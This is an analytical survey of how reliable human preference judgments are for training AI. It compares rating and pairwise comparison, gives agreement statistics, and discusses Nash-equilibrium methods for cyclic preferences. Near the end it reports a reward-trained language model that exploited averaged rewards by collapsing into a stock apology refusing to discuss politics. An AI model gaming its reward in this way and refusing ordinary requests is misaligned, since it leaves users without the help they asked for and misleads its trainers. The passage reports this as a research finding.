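*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test of consistency over time. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The AI had written one answer with access to personal facts about the participant and the other without them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices.

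When people compared the same two answers twice, they preferred the same one both times in 68.0 percent of cases, as we would expect if they picked their favorite four times out of five. Some of those who didn't repeat their choice may have called the second comparison a tie rather than chosen the other answer. But the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, so people may be even less consistent about answers that are more alike.

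When asked again after three days, people repeated 73.9 percent of the choices they had first called "much better", but only 58.6 percent of those they had called "slightly better". The researchers considered the second group too unreliable for testing their models and dropped it. The gap fits the claim that people judge obvious cases well, although they failed to repeat about a quarter of even their strong preferences. The groups were also small, with 46 comparisons in the first and 29 in the second. If strength of preference made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in six.

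People's general wishes for AI behavior seem steadier than their particular judgments. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Ninety-two percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with one's own words. In the same experiment, the model a person scored highest was also their top-ranked model in only 68.8 percent of trials.

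### Does agreement rise with the gap?

Under Thurstone's model, raters agree less often when the answers are closer in quality. Two raters with the same tastes who each choose the better answer 98 percent of the time will agree in 96 percent of cases. If the answers are so close that each rater chooses the better one only 58 percent of the time, they will agree in 51 percent of cases, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

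Several studies find that judges agree less when the outputs they compare are close in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examined experts who compared long, researched answers from six AI systems, some of them about equally good. The experts agreed substantially more when the analysis kept only three systems, one good, one middling and one poor. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had readers compare texts of similar quality from leading models. Agreement was weak for all three pairings of models, and sometimes near zero or negative. An earlier study had validated the scale these readers used on human stories and a mix of 2023 models, many of them weak, where the differences in quality were large enough for readers to notice.

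The paper attributes the weak agreement to readers' individual tastes. But noise alone would produce agreement near zero when the texts are nearly equal. Negative agreement is harder to explain by noise. Unless it is an accident of a small sample, some readers must consistently like what others dislike.

Ratings of harm are less conclusive. Li and colleagues found that people disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harmfulness, and less about the extremes. But the scale may explain some of this pattern, because scores near 0 or 100 have less room to vary, and people had been given examples of how to rate the clearest cases at each end.

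A good test also needs a measure of the gap in quality that doesn't come from the judgment being tested. In the three-day experiment, the same first judgment supplied both the choice and its strength, so an error in the choice could also have inflated the strength. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by using HelpSteer3, a data set in which several people compare each pair of answers and say how strongly they prefer one. When one person's judgment was held back, the strength of the others' preferences predicted whether that person agreed with them. According to the paper, this result can't distinguish a larger difference in quality from a pair that is easier to judge.

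How people read may also indicate which pairs of answers are close. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that people who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two answers at least twice, which the researchers take as a sign of indecision. Rereading was more common among people who agreed.

How a study counts ties also affects how bad disagreement looks. Two people who compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same verdict in 44 percent of cases and preferred opposite ideas in 10 percent. In the remaining 46 percent, one saw a tie where the other saw a winner. When training an agent, wrongly calling a tie does less harm than preferring the worse answer, because it withholds a reward instead of giving it to the worse answer.

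Human raters can also agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored answers from language models, and the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 30 on a 100-point scale, this would imply a typical error of only about 5.5 points. If the answers were closer in quality, with a true standard deviation of 3 points, raters making the same typical error would have a correlation of only about 0.23.

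## Is it more reliable to compare two outputs than to score each one?

When the same person scores two outputs, subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that person's general strictness. A direct comparison is worth asking for only if it is more reliable than this subtraction. To find out, researchers have to have people judge the same items both ways.

Nihar Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 workers and randomly assigned each worker to one of two versions. In the scoring version, the worker typed a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the comparing version, the worker saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. To compare error rates, they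 turned the scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

Five of the tasks had right answers. Taglines for a product and the relevance of search results had none, so "error" there means the share of answers that disagreed with each other. The figures changed when Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, reported the experiments again, and the journal version by Shah and others (2016) keeps the revised ones:

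| Task | Error in 2014, comparing / scoring | Revised error, comparing / scoring | Revised median time, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
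| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparing does better than scoring on every task, most strikingly for distances. In the revised figures, the advantage for distances shrinks from 29 points to 3, and scoring does slightly better for taglines. Comparing still does much better for circles and piano notes, which people can compare directly by eye or ear. Judging taglines is probably the task most like judging an AI system's answers, and in both formats the workers disagreed on taglines nearly as often as coin tosses would.

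Comparing also took less time in every task. But the times are for whole tasks, and a worker comparing pairs may have fewer answers to give, so one comparison is not necessarily faster than one score.

In most of the tasks, people's direct comparisons were more accurate than choices derived from their scores. If people compared two items by privately scoring each and picking the higher score, their comparisons should be no more accurate than the derived choices, because processing data can't add information to it (a result from information theory called the data processing inequality). Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by scoring first, and they cite the theory of relative judgment by Stewart, Brown and Chater in support. For example, someone can see which of two circles is bigger without knowing what share of the box either one fills. Differences in how generously workers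 score can't explain the gap in accuracy, because each derived choice came from two answers by the same worker.

### How much less noisy must comparisons be?

Scoring can be more informative than comparison even when its error rate is higher, because a comparison yields only one bit of information and a score can yield more. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives better estimates of every item's quality from the same number of judgments.

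Suppose there are *d* items with qualities between −*B* and *B*, and *n* judgments spread evenly over them. A score is the item's quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σc. A comparison follows Thurstone's model, with noise of standard deviation σo in the perceived difference. The theorem concerns the minimax risk, which is the average squared error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case. For scoring, the risk per item is

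*d*σc² / *n*

For comparing, when *n* is large enough, it lies between

0.0008κ × *d*σo² / *n*  and  (5/κ²) × *d*σo² / *n*

where κ = Φ(2*B*/σo) × (1 − Φ(2*B*/σo)), the probability of a right answer times the probability of a wrong one for the widest possible gap. Both formats improve in the same way as *n* grows, so the choice between them depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, not on how many judgments a designer can afford.

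If *B* = 1 and σo = 2, then Φ(1) is 0.841 and κ is 0.134. The upper limit on the risk from comparing is 5/0.134² × 4, or about 1,120, times *d*/*n*. The theorem therefore guarantees that comparing has the lower risk only if σc² exceeds about 1,120, which means scoring noise above about 33. The lower limit is 0.0008 × 0.134 × 4, or 0.00043, times *d*/*n*, so scoring is guaranteed to have the lower risk only if its noise is below about 0.02. Because qualities span only 2 points, a rater with a noise of 33 would be useless and one with a noise of 0.02 would be almost perfect. In practically every real case, then, the theorem doesn't determine which method is better.

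The limits are this far apart because their constants are loose, and a standard large-sample calculation gives a much narrower range. When two items are nearly equal, a Thurstone comparison provides 2/π, or 64 percent, of the information in an equally noisy numerical measurement of their difference. When the gap between them is as large as the noise, it provides 44 percent. If the comparisons cover all pairs of many items, this puts the risk from comparing between 0.79 and 1.14 times *d*σo²/*n*. In the example, the two formats then have equal risk at a scoring noise between 1.8 and 2.1.

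By the same calculation, comparing and scoring items of similar quality are equally good uses of an overseer's effort when the noise in a comparison, σo, is about 1.13 times the noise in a single score, σc. The difference between two independent scores has a noise of 1.41σc. A direct comparison therefore has to be about 20 percent less noisy than that difference, or else faster, to be the better use of effort. This assumes that Thurstone's model is right and that judgments are plentiful.

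The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues covers a wider class of models but doesn't narrow the gap in the theorem. It leaves the constants unspecified and the exact boundary to future work. *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, by Lee and Courtade, later improved the lower limits, which determine when scoring is certain to be the better method. Shah and colleagues' practical advice, which doesn't depend on the constants, is to try both formats on a few items with known answers, measure the noise in each, and then choose.

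They also pooled the answers of five random workers per format, repeating this 100 times, for the three tasks where this was possible. Comparing gave a much smaller squared error than scoring for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, scoring had a slightly smaller error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparing recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. For distances, the rank correlation with the truth (Kendall's tau) was 0.547 from comparisons and 0.085 from scores.

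The correlation of 0.085 is hard to reconcile with the revised error table. It means that the pooled scores put about 46 percent of pairs in the wrong order, which matches the 2014 error rate, not the revised 20 percent. Pooling should have reduced the errors of individual workers, but a few wild guesses may have dominated the averages. Either way, the distance task is poor evidence for a large advantage.

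A designer who uses comparisons must also choose which pairs to compare. Shah and colleagues show that, for *d* items and *n* comparisons, the total squared error is proportional to *d*²/*n* if people compare every item with every other, or every item with one common item. If people compare each item only with its neighbors in a list, the error grows at least as fast as *d*³/*n*, because errors add up along the list between the first and last items. In experiments with 140 workers per task, comparing every pair worked best and comparing only neighbors worked worst. If no comparison links two groups of items, more data on the same pairs cannot put them on one scale.

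### Learning from comparisons of short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of one- or two-second clips. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to the choices. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

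"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is important in the history of training from comparisons, but it contains little evidence that comparisons are less noisy than scores. Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, but they give no measurements of this.

The researchers tested scores against comparisons using simulated labels. A program with access to the true reward provided either the exact total for each clip or a label showing which of two clips had the higher total. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, neither format was consistently better. Because neither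 kind of label contained human error, the test is evidence about how easily a model learns from each format, not about how noisy human raters are when they use it.

On Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on one task where human feedback worked better because people also favored clips in which the robot stayed upright. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however obvious the pair. Under this assumption, people still get 5 percent of the most obvious pairs wrong, whereas in the plain Bradley-Terry model, errors vanish as the gap in quality between the two options grows.

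### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on answers from a language model. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared pairs of answers and could call them equal. For 500 pairs, the researchers pooled three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the ratings led to the same verdict as the comparisons. They put the disagreement at 58 percent for people and 59.4 percent for GPT-3.5, a language model that they had judge answers in both formats, though their tables give the two figures the other way round. These are the human results, as shares of all 500 pairs:

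| | Compared as equal | First answer preferred | Second answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement between the two formats comes from ties. In 45.0 percent of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats favored opposite answers in only 14.2 percent. Ties are common in the ratings partly because the raters gave a large share of the answers the top score of 7. Still, in the 41.5 percent of pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners conflicted about a third of the time.

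The format may not have caused the conflict, because different people did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the comparing format, giving half a point when only one side called a pair equal. By that rule, a fourth person agreed with the verdict of three others 62.7 percent of the time. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1 percent agreement between formats (40.6 plus half of 45.0). So changing the format and the people together produced no more disagreement than changing the people alone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since pooled judgments should be steadier than a single person's, so the format may still have had some effect.

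Bansal and colleagues also had people rate two answers shown together, again from 1 to 7, and compared the resulting order with the one from separate ratings. The disagreement was 58 percent here too, even though both orders came from ratings. They suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers at once. But ordinary noise in the ratings of similarly good answers could produce the same result, and the pairs with conflicting verdicts did have closer ratings than the pairs with matching ones.

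Some raters' explanations support the idea that the format changes what raters pay attention to. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down heavily for not following the instructions and gave the other an average score.

The format people used to judge answers also affected which training method seemed to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, random picks won 33.9 percent of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2 percent, and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1 percent. When people rated answers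 instead, the ratings-trained model gained 5 points over random picks and the comparison-trained model gained 4.3.

If each format leads judges to weigh qualities differently, a reward model will learn the weighting of the format it trained on, and judges who use that format will then favor its picks. This is a plausible explanation for the result, but the advantage was clear under only one format and disappeared under the other. With 553 instructions, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 2 points, so the 0.7-point lead for the model trained on ratings is too small to distinguish from chance. A designer who tests a system only with the kind of judgment used to train it could easily overestimate the improvement.

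### Scores and choices from the same people

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of different raters by having the same people score and compare answers. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on several five-point scales, including helpfulness. They then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Usually three to five people judged each pair.

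Annotators' choices between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the answers' helpfulness ratings, very unlike the conflict that Bansal and colleagues found. But these annotators saw both answers while rating them and stated their preference immediately afterwards. Someone who had just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 was unlikely to prefer the second.

People agreed much less with each other. Agreement on raw preferences was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count for more. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised the agreement to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Such filtering may well give a reward model cleaner data, but it would raise the agreement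 even if the discarded judgments were the correct ones, so 0.489 is the better guide to how reliably people compare.

When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale. That may be right, but they keep only the three most similar judgments for each pair, which can make random choices look consistent. Suppose two answers are equally good and each annotator tosses a coin to decide which to call "slightly better". Three annotators would all agree 25 percent of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5 percent of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree. In all of these cases, the three judgments kept would look like a consistent preference.

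Wang and colleagues used the data to train reward models in both ways. The ratings model learned to predict the helpfulness score. For the comparisons, they tried three loss functions, formulas for the penalty that training tries to reduce. Write *g* for the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, σ for the Bradley-Terry curve, and *m* for the stated strength of preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

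- Regular: −log σ(*g*)
- Margin: −log σ(*g* − *m*)
- Scaled: −*m* log σ(*g*)

The regular loss ignores how strong a preference is. The margin loss requires a larger reward gap for a stronger preference, treating each step of strength as one unit of reward. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a pair once for each step, so a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, but the loss doesn't require a particular gap.

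| Lead *g* | Strength *m* | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers in 2,985 cases, the ratings model scored 93.0. The comparison models scored 91.5 with either the regular or the margin loss, and 92.7 with the scaled loss. When Wang and colleagues trained the ratings model further on comparisons with the scaled loss, its score rose to 93.7. They conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in it, and that the two formats complement each other.

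The differences are small for a test of this size, where chance alone accounts for about half a point. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, stopped using RewardBench because the best reward models were scoring above 95 percent and because it contains giveaways, such as correct mathematical answers that are laid out differently from the wrong ones. Near-equal scores on RewardBench are therefore weak evidence that the formats are equally good. RewardBench also tests only the order of two answers, so a ratings model gets no credit for its meaningful scale. The ratings model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, as in its training data. The final comparison model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and are meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

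Asking annotators how strongly they prefer one output also brings back some of the problems with rating scales. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one company mostly chose "better" rather than "slightly better", while those from another company, who judged the non-English prompts, gave weak preferences much more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the non-English prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. If the annotators' training caused the difference, a reward model that uses preference strengths would learn the companies' rating habits as well as people's preferences.

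### Is it the choice or the side-by-side view?

A comparison differs from a separate score in two ways, because the rater sees both outputs together and answers with a choice. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, pulled these apart. Professional translators judged translations in three formats, and the same three people judged each translation every time. In one format, they saw a single translation and marked its errors, from which the researchers computed a score. In another, they marked errors with two translations side by side. In the last, they saw two translations and just said which was better. This is the agreement on which translation was better, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

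| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choice between two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Errors marked in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Choosing the better of two translations barely improved on scoring each one separately. The best results, particularly for German, came from people who saw both translations and marked the errors in each. Song and colleagues suggest that a plain choice makes the translator weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, whereas marking errors makes them spell out their reasons. The researchers deliberately picked translation systems of similar quality, which made the test hard, and agreement was low in every format. They estimate that a plain choice costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

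The side-by-side view also made the translators more consistent. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked the same words in 27 percent of cases for Chinese and 45 percent for German. When they saw the two together, the figures rose to 68 and 79 percent. Much of this increase could come from translators copying their marks from one side of the screen to the other. But copying doesn't explain why consistency also rose, to 47 and 64 percent, between translations that never appeared together.

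Other recent studies mostly favor comparisons, by varying amounts. In a small test with image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that people who compared were faster, and that most of them agreed completely when choosing between two images with their captions. It also reports agreement of 70 to 100 percent for orders derived from ratings. Agreement that high suggests the pairs were easy, in which case the format would make little difference. With AI judges instead of people, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found a correlation between two judges of 0.71 for comparisons and 0.36 for separate scores, and *Elo-Evolve* (2026) estimated the noise in comparisons at less than a quarter of the noise in scores. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* found that some experts' rankings of long answers matched their own scores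 much better than other experts' did.

The most closely matched human study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts each for flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Each expert both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, on five qualities such as brush technique and composition. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how well the five rankings matched, with 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of subject and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities.

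The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 ratings. Having about 12 times as many judgments would have averaged out some of the noise in the comparisons, so the raw figures make a single comparison look more reliable than it is. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage with equal numbers of judgments. A five-point scale also forces many ties among 50 paintings, and a finer scale might have narrowed the difference.

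Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings. The experts compared landscapes only with landscapes and figures only with figures, so the comparisons couldn't show whether the best landscape was as good as the best figure painting. The researchers took the order from the comparisons and fixed the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.157 on the five-point scale with these fixed points, and 0.282 without them. An overseer who only wants the best of 16 answers to one prompt doesn't need such fixed points, but comparisons among those 16 can't show whether even the best one is good enough to use.

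## What should an agent do when comparisons contradict each other?

An overseer may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, either through carelessness or because people's preferences are sometimes circular. The agent still has to act, and Christiano proposes leaving the contradiction in the data and treating the comparisons as the rules of a game.

Two copies of the agent face the same situation, and one proposes action *a* while the other proposes *a*′. The overseer compares the actions and rewards the first copy with C(*a*, *a*′), the size of *a*'s lead over *a*′. The second copy receives C(*a*′, *a*), the same number with the opposite sign, so one copy's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Training makes each copy's better-rewarded actions more likely. If training converges, it reaches an equilibrium, where neither copy can do better by changing only its own choices. A single agent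 can play both sides by proposing two actions for the same situation.

Suppose A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.4. An agent that always plays the same action will lose to an opponent that plays whatever beats it, so the agent has to randomize. Let it play A, B and C with probabilities *p*, *q* and *r*. If any action earned more than zero on average against this mixture, the opponent would switch to it. At the equilibrium, all three therefore earn exactly zero:

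- A earns 0.6*q* − 0.4*r* = 0
- B earns 0.2*r* − 0.6*p* = 0
- C earns 0.4*p* − 0.2*q* = 0

The first line gives *q* = 2*r*/3 and the second gives *p* = *r*/3. The probabilities add up to 1, so the agent plays A one time in six, B one time in three and C half the time.

Now add an action D that loses to each of the others by 0.1:

| Action | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the mixture |
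|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An agent that played D a tenth of the time would lose 0.01 on average to an opponent that kept to the mixture, and it could avoid the loss by dropping D. So the agent never plays D at the equilibrium, however narrowly D loses. If D beat the other three, the agent would always play D, and the contradiction among A, B and C would not affect its choice.

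The probabilities do not measure how good each action is. If A's lead over B grew from 0.6 to 1, the agent would play A less often (12.5 percent of the time instead of 16.7) and C more often (62.5 percent instead of 50), because A would be more tempting for the opponent and C beats A.

### What a single score does with the same cycle

A score for each action would have to satisfy V(A) − V(B) = 0.6, V(B) − V(C) = 0.2 and V(C) − V(A) = 0.4. Adding the three equations gives 0 on the left and 1.2 on the right, so no such scores exist. The least-squares fit gives A and C 0.07 each and B −0.13, and it gets each lead wrong by 0.4.

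An agent that maximizes these scores never plays B and has no reason to choose between A and C, so a tiny change in the data decides which one it plays. If A's lead over B were 0.61 instead of 0.6, A would have the highest score and the agent would play only A, even though C beats A by 0.4. The equilibrium probabilities would each move by less than half a percentage point. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about a population with different tastes, where a slight change in the mix can change which answer scores highest.

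Scores also depend on which pairs people compared, as Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) show in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. If nobody compares A with C, the remaining comparisons rank A first. If the missing comparison is A with B, B ranks first, and if it is B with C, C ranks first. The game doesn't remove this problem entirely, because someone or something still has to guess the missing comparison.

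Scores do better when the cycle is a mistake. Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.2, and B is truly better than C by 0.2, but the overseer always wrongly says that C beats A by 0.1. The equilibrium plays A and C 40 percent of the time each and B 20 percent, which is no better on average than always playing B. The least-squares scores still put A first, because they are fitted to all three comparisons together and the two correct ones outweigh the error. The equilibrium is computed as if every comparison were correct. If the overseer's error varied and averaged to zero, the agent would also end up always playing A in the game.

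### What the equilibrium guarantees

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) calls the agent's equilibrium strategy a von Neumann winner. This is a randomized choice with at least a 50 percent chance of beating any single available action. The paper was motivated by problems such as web search, where an engine can mix the results of two rankings and learn from a user's response which is better. A von Neumann winner always exists, by von Neumann's 1928 theorem about zero-sum games. If some action beats every other, the only von Neumann winner is to choose that action every time. Where C measures amounts, as in the example, the guarantee applies to the average margin rather than the share of wins.

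Duplicates don't affect the guarantee, which matters for an agent that often produces nearly the same answer twice. In the example, A and C have the same average margin against the other two actions, 0.1. Adding an exact copy of B raises A's average to 0.27 and lowers C's to 0, because A's win over B now counts twice. A rule that picks the action with the best average would then break the tie in favor of A. At the equilibrium, the two copies of B share its one-third probability.

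Christiano adds a guarantee that, for each action the agent plays, no alternative does better against everything in the mixture. For instance, the overseer prefers A to B by a wide margin, but B does better against C, beating it by 0.2 while A loses to it by 0.4. Christiano thinks this guarantee is basically enough to be happy with an AI's behavior.

The guarantee seems too weak for some uses because it holds only on average over the agent's random choices. In a cycle, whichever action the agent takes, the overseer would have preferred another available one. For example, the agent plays C half the time, and each time the overseer would have preferred B. The equilibrium also inherits any bias in the comparisons, so an overseer who favors long answers will get long answers.

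The equilibrium is also limited to actions that someone has proposed. If A, B and C are all bad drafts of a letter, the agent will choose among them at random, and the comparisons won't show that a good draft was possible. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, identify exploration as a key obstacle for methods of this kind. They show that with the standard method, learning can become exponentially harder as the penalty for departing from the original model weakens, because ordinary updates may not lead the agent to try enough new answers. They add a step that deliberately searches for new answers, which helps, but the guarantee still covers only answers the agent can produce.

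### When only one action can happen

The overseer may want to see what an action leads to before judging it. This is easy with two drafts of a letter, because the overseer can read both. But an agent that manages a company's servers can either restart a machine or leave it running. Someone has to choose one, and the overseer has to guess what the other would have led to.

Suppose the overseer's typical error is 3 points for an action with visible results and 9 points for one with imagined results, and the errors are independent. If the overseer could see both results, the typical error in the comparison would be √(9 + 9), or 4.2 points. If one result is imagined, it is √(9 + 81), or 9.5 points. The variance is five times as large, so the overseer needs five times as many comparisons for the same precision. Christiano accepts the extra variance, arguing that reinforcement learning already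 has to handle variance of this kind.

Overseers' guesses may also be biased, for example if they imagine that the untried action would have gone smoothly. Choosing at random which of the two actions to carry out partly corrects this. If the overseer overrates every untried action by the same amount, each proposal benefits equally often, and the bias becomes extra noise.

### From two players to one language model

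Playing this game with a language model takes far more comparisons than people can make, so Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which reads two answers to a prompt and predicts which one people would prefer. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a 2024 paper on such models, gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. The answers can be pictured as points on a circle, where each point beats those a short way ahead of it, so going all the way round produces a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach.

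Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the game doesn't need two separate learners. They sample several attempts from one agent and reward each by its win rate against the others, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* does. An attempt's reward therefore changes as the agent changes. If the agent plays A, B and C equally often, the average margins favor A and C, so it starts to play B less. A then has fewer chances to beat B and mostly loses to C. As C becomes more common, B becomes worth playing again because it beats C.

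The agent can go on circling like this without settling. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the agent's versions during training approaches the equilibrium, but storing every version of a large language model is impractical. Munos and colleagues instead have the agent compete against a blend of its current and original versions, and prove that with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the latest version converges without averaging. Their proof covers a simplified setting in which the agent can adjust the probability of each answer separately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence in a more realistic setting, but adds a stabilizing step because its analysis suggests that plain self-play may be unstable.

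Pásztor and colleagues object to the equilibrium because it makes the agent answer at random, which is undesirable where people need consistent answers. They instead have a Leader answer first and a Follower, who has seen that answer, try to beat it. The Leader does best by choosing the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. In the cycle above, A can lose by 0.4, B by 0.6 and C by only 0.2, so the Leader always plays C and the Follower always replies with B. This removes the randomness, and a user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another. But the overseer still prefers B to the Leader's answer.

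### Do these methods beat a learned score?

Swamy and colleagues simulated three groups of people, each with a consistent ranking of three options, whose combined preferences formed a cycle. Their agent learned to choose each option with almost exactly its equilibrium probability, while an agent trained with a reward model typically settled on a single option. In another test, a simulated walking robot's position lost to any position up to 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle, and positions further from the center did better. The robot learned to keep moving in circles.

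When the simulated preferences came from an ordinary reward, the win-rate method learned at least as well as the reward model in some tasks. When the comparisons contained random errors, it matched the reward model in some tasks and did noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues had expected this, because their agent used each comparison directly, whereas a reward model averages over many. A preference model might recover some of that averaging, but they left this for later work.

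Results with language models are harder to interpret. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had a larger model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries. Summaries from a model trained by plain self-play beat those from a model trained with a reward model 48.9 percent of the time. Six versions that used a blended opponent won between 28 and 60 percent of the time, depending on how much of the original model went into the blend. The researchers say they did not intend the experiment to show that either approach is superior.

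Pásztor and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on a small language model. They trained five reward models on human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and brevity, and used the reward models' votes to decide which of two answers was better. By this measure, the Nash-trained model beat one trained on the average of the five rewards 61 percent of the time. But the reward-trained model had collapsed into repeating a stock apology for being unable to discuss politics. Voting that ranks real attempts above this apology only 61 percent of the time is a poor measure of quality, and the same voting had supplied the training signal.

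The collapse suggests that averaging the five scores was easy to exploit, since the apology scored very well on brevity and simplicity. But a stronger penalty for departing from the original model might have prevented the collapse. The researchers tried three penalties and chose the weakest, based on win rate against the original model.

They also found cycles among 20 answers for 57 percent of the prompts. That share is high partly because 20 answers contain 1,140 triples, and one cycle is enough for a prompt to count. The five reward models matched the human ratings on new answers only 59 to 78 percent of the time, so some of the cycles may come from errors in the models rather than from conflict between the qualities people value.

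Tsai, Nanda and colleagues reproduced Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). Over three rounds, their model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which assumes the Bradley-Terry model and here used a fixed set of comparisons, reached 37.0 percent. However, the practical version of the Nash method has GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 6 and builds its comparisons from those ratings. Comparisons that come from a single set of ratings can't form a cycle, so the improvement must come from something other than handling cycles, such as judging fresh answers in each round or including GPT-4o's own answers among the candidates. GPT-4o was also the final judge, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

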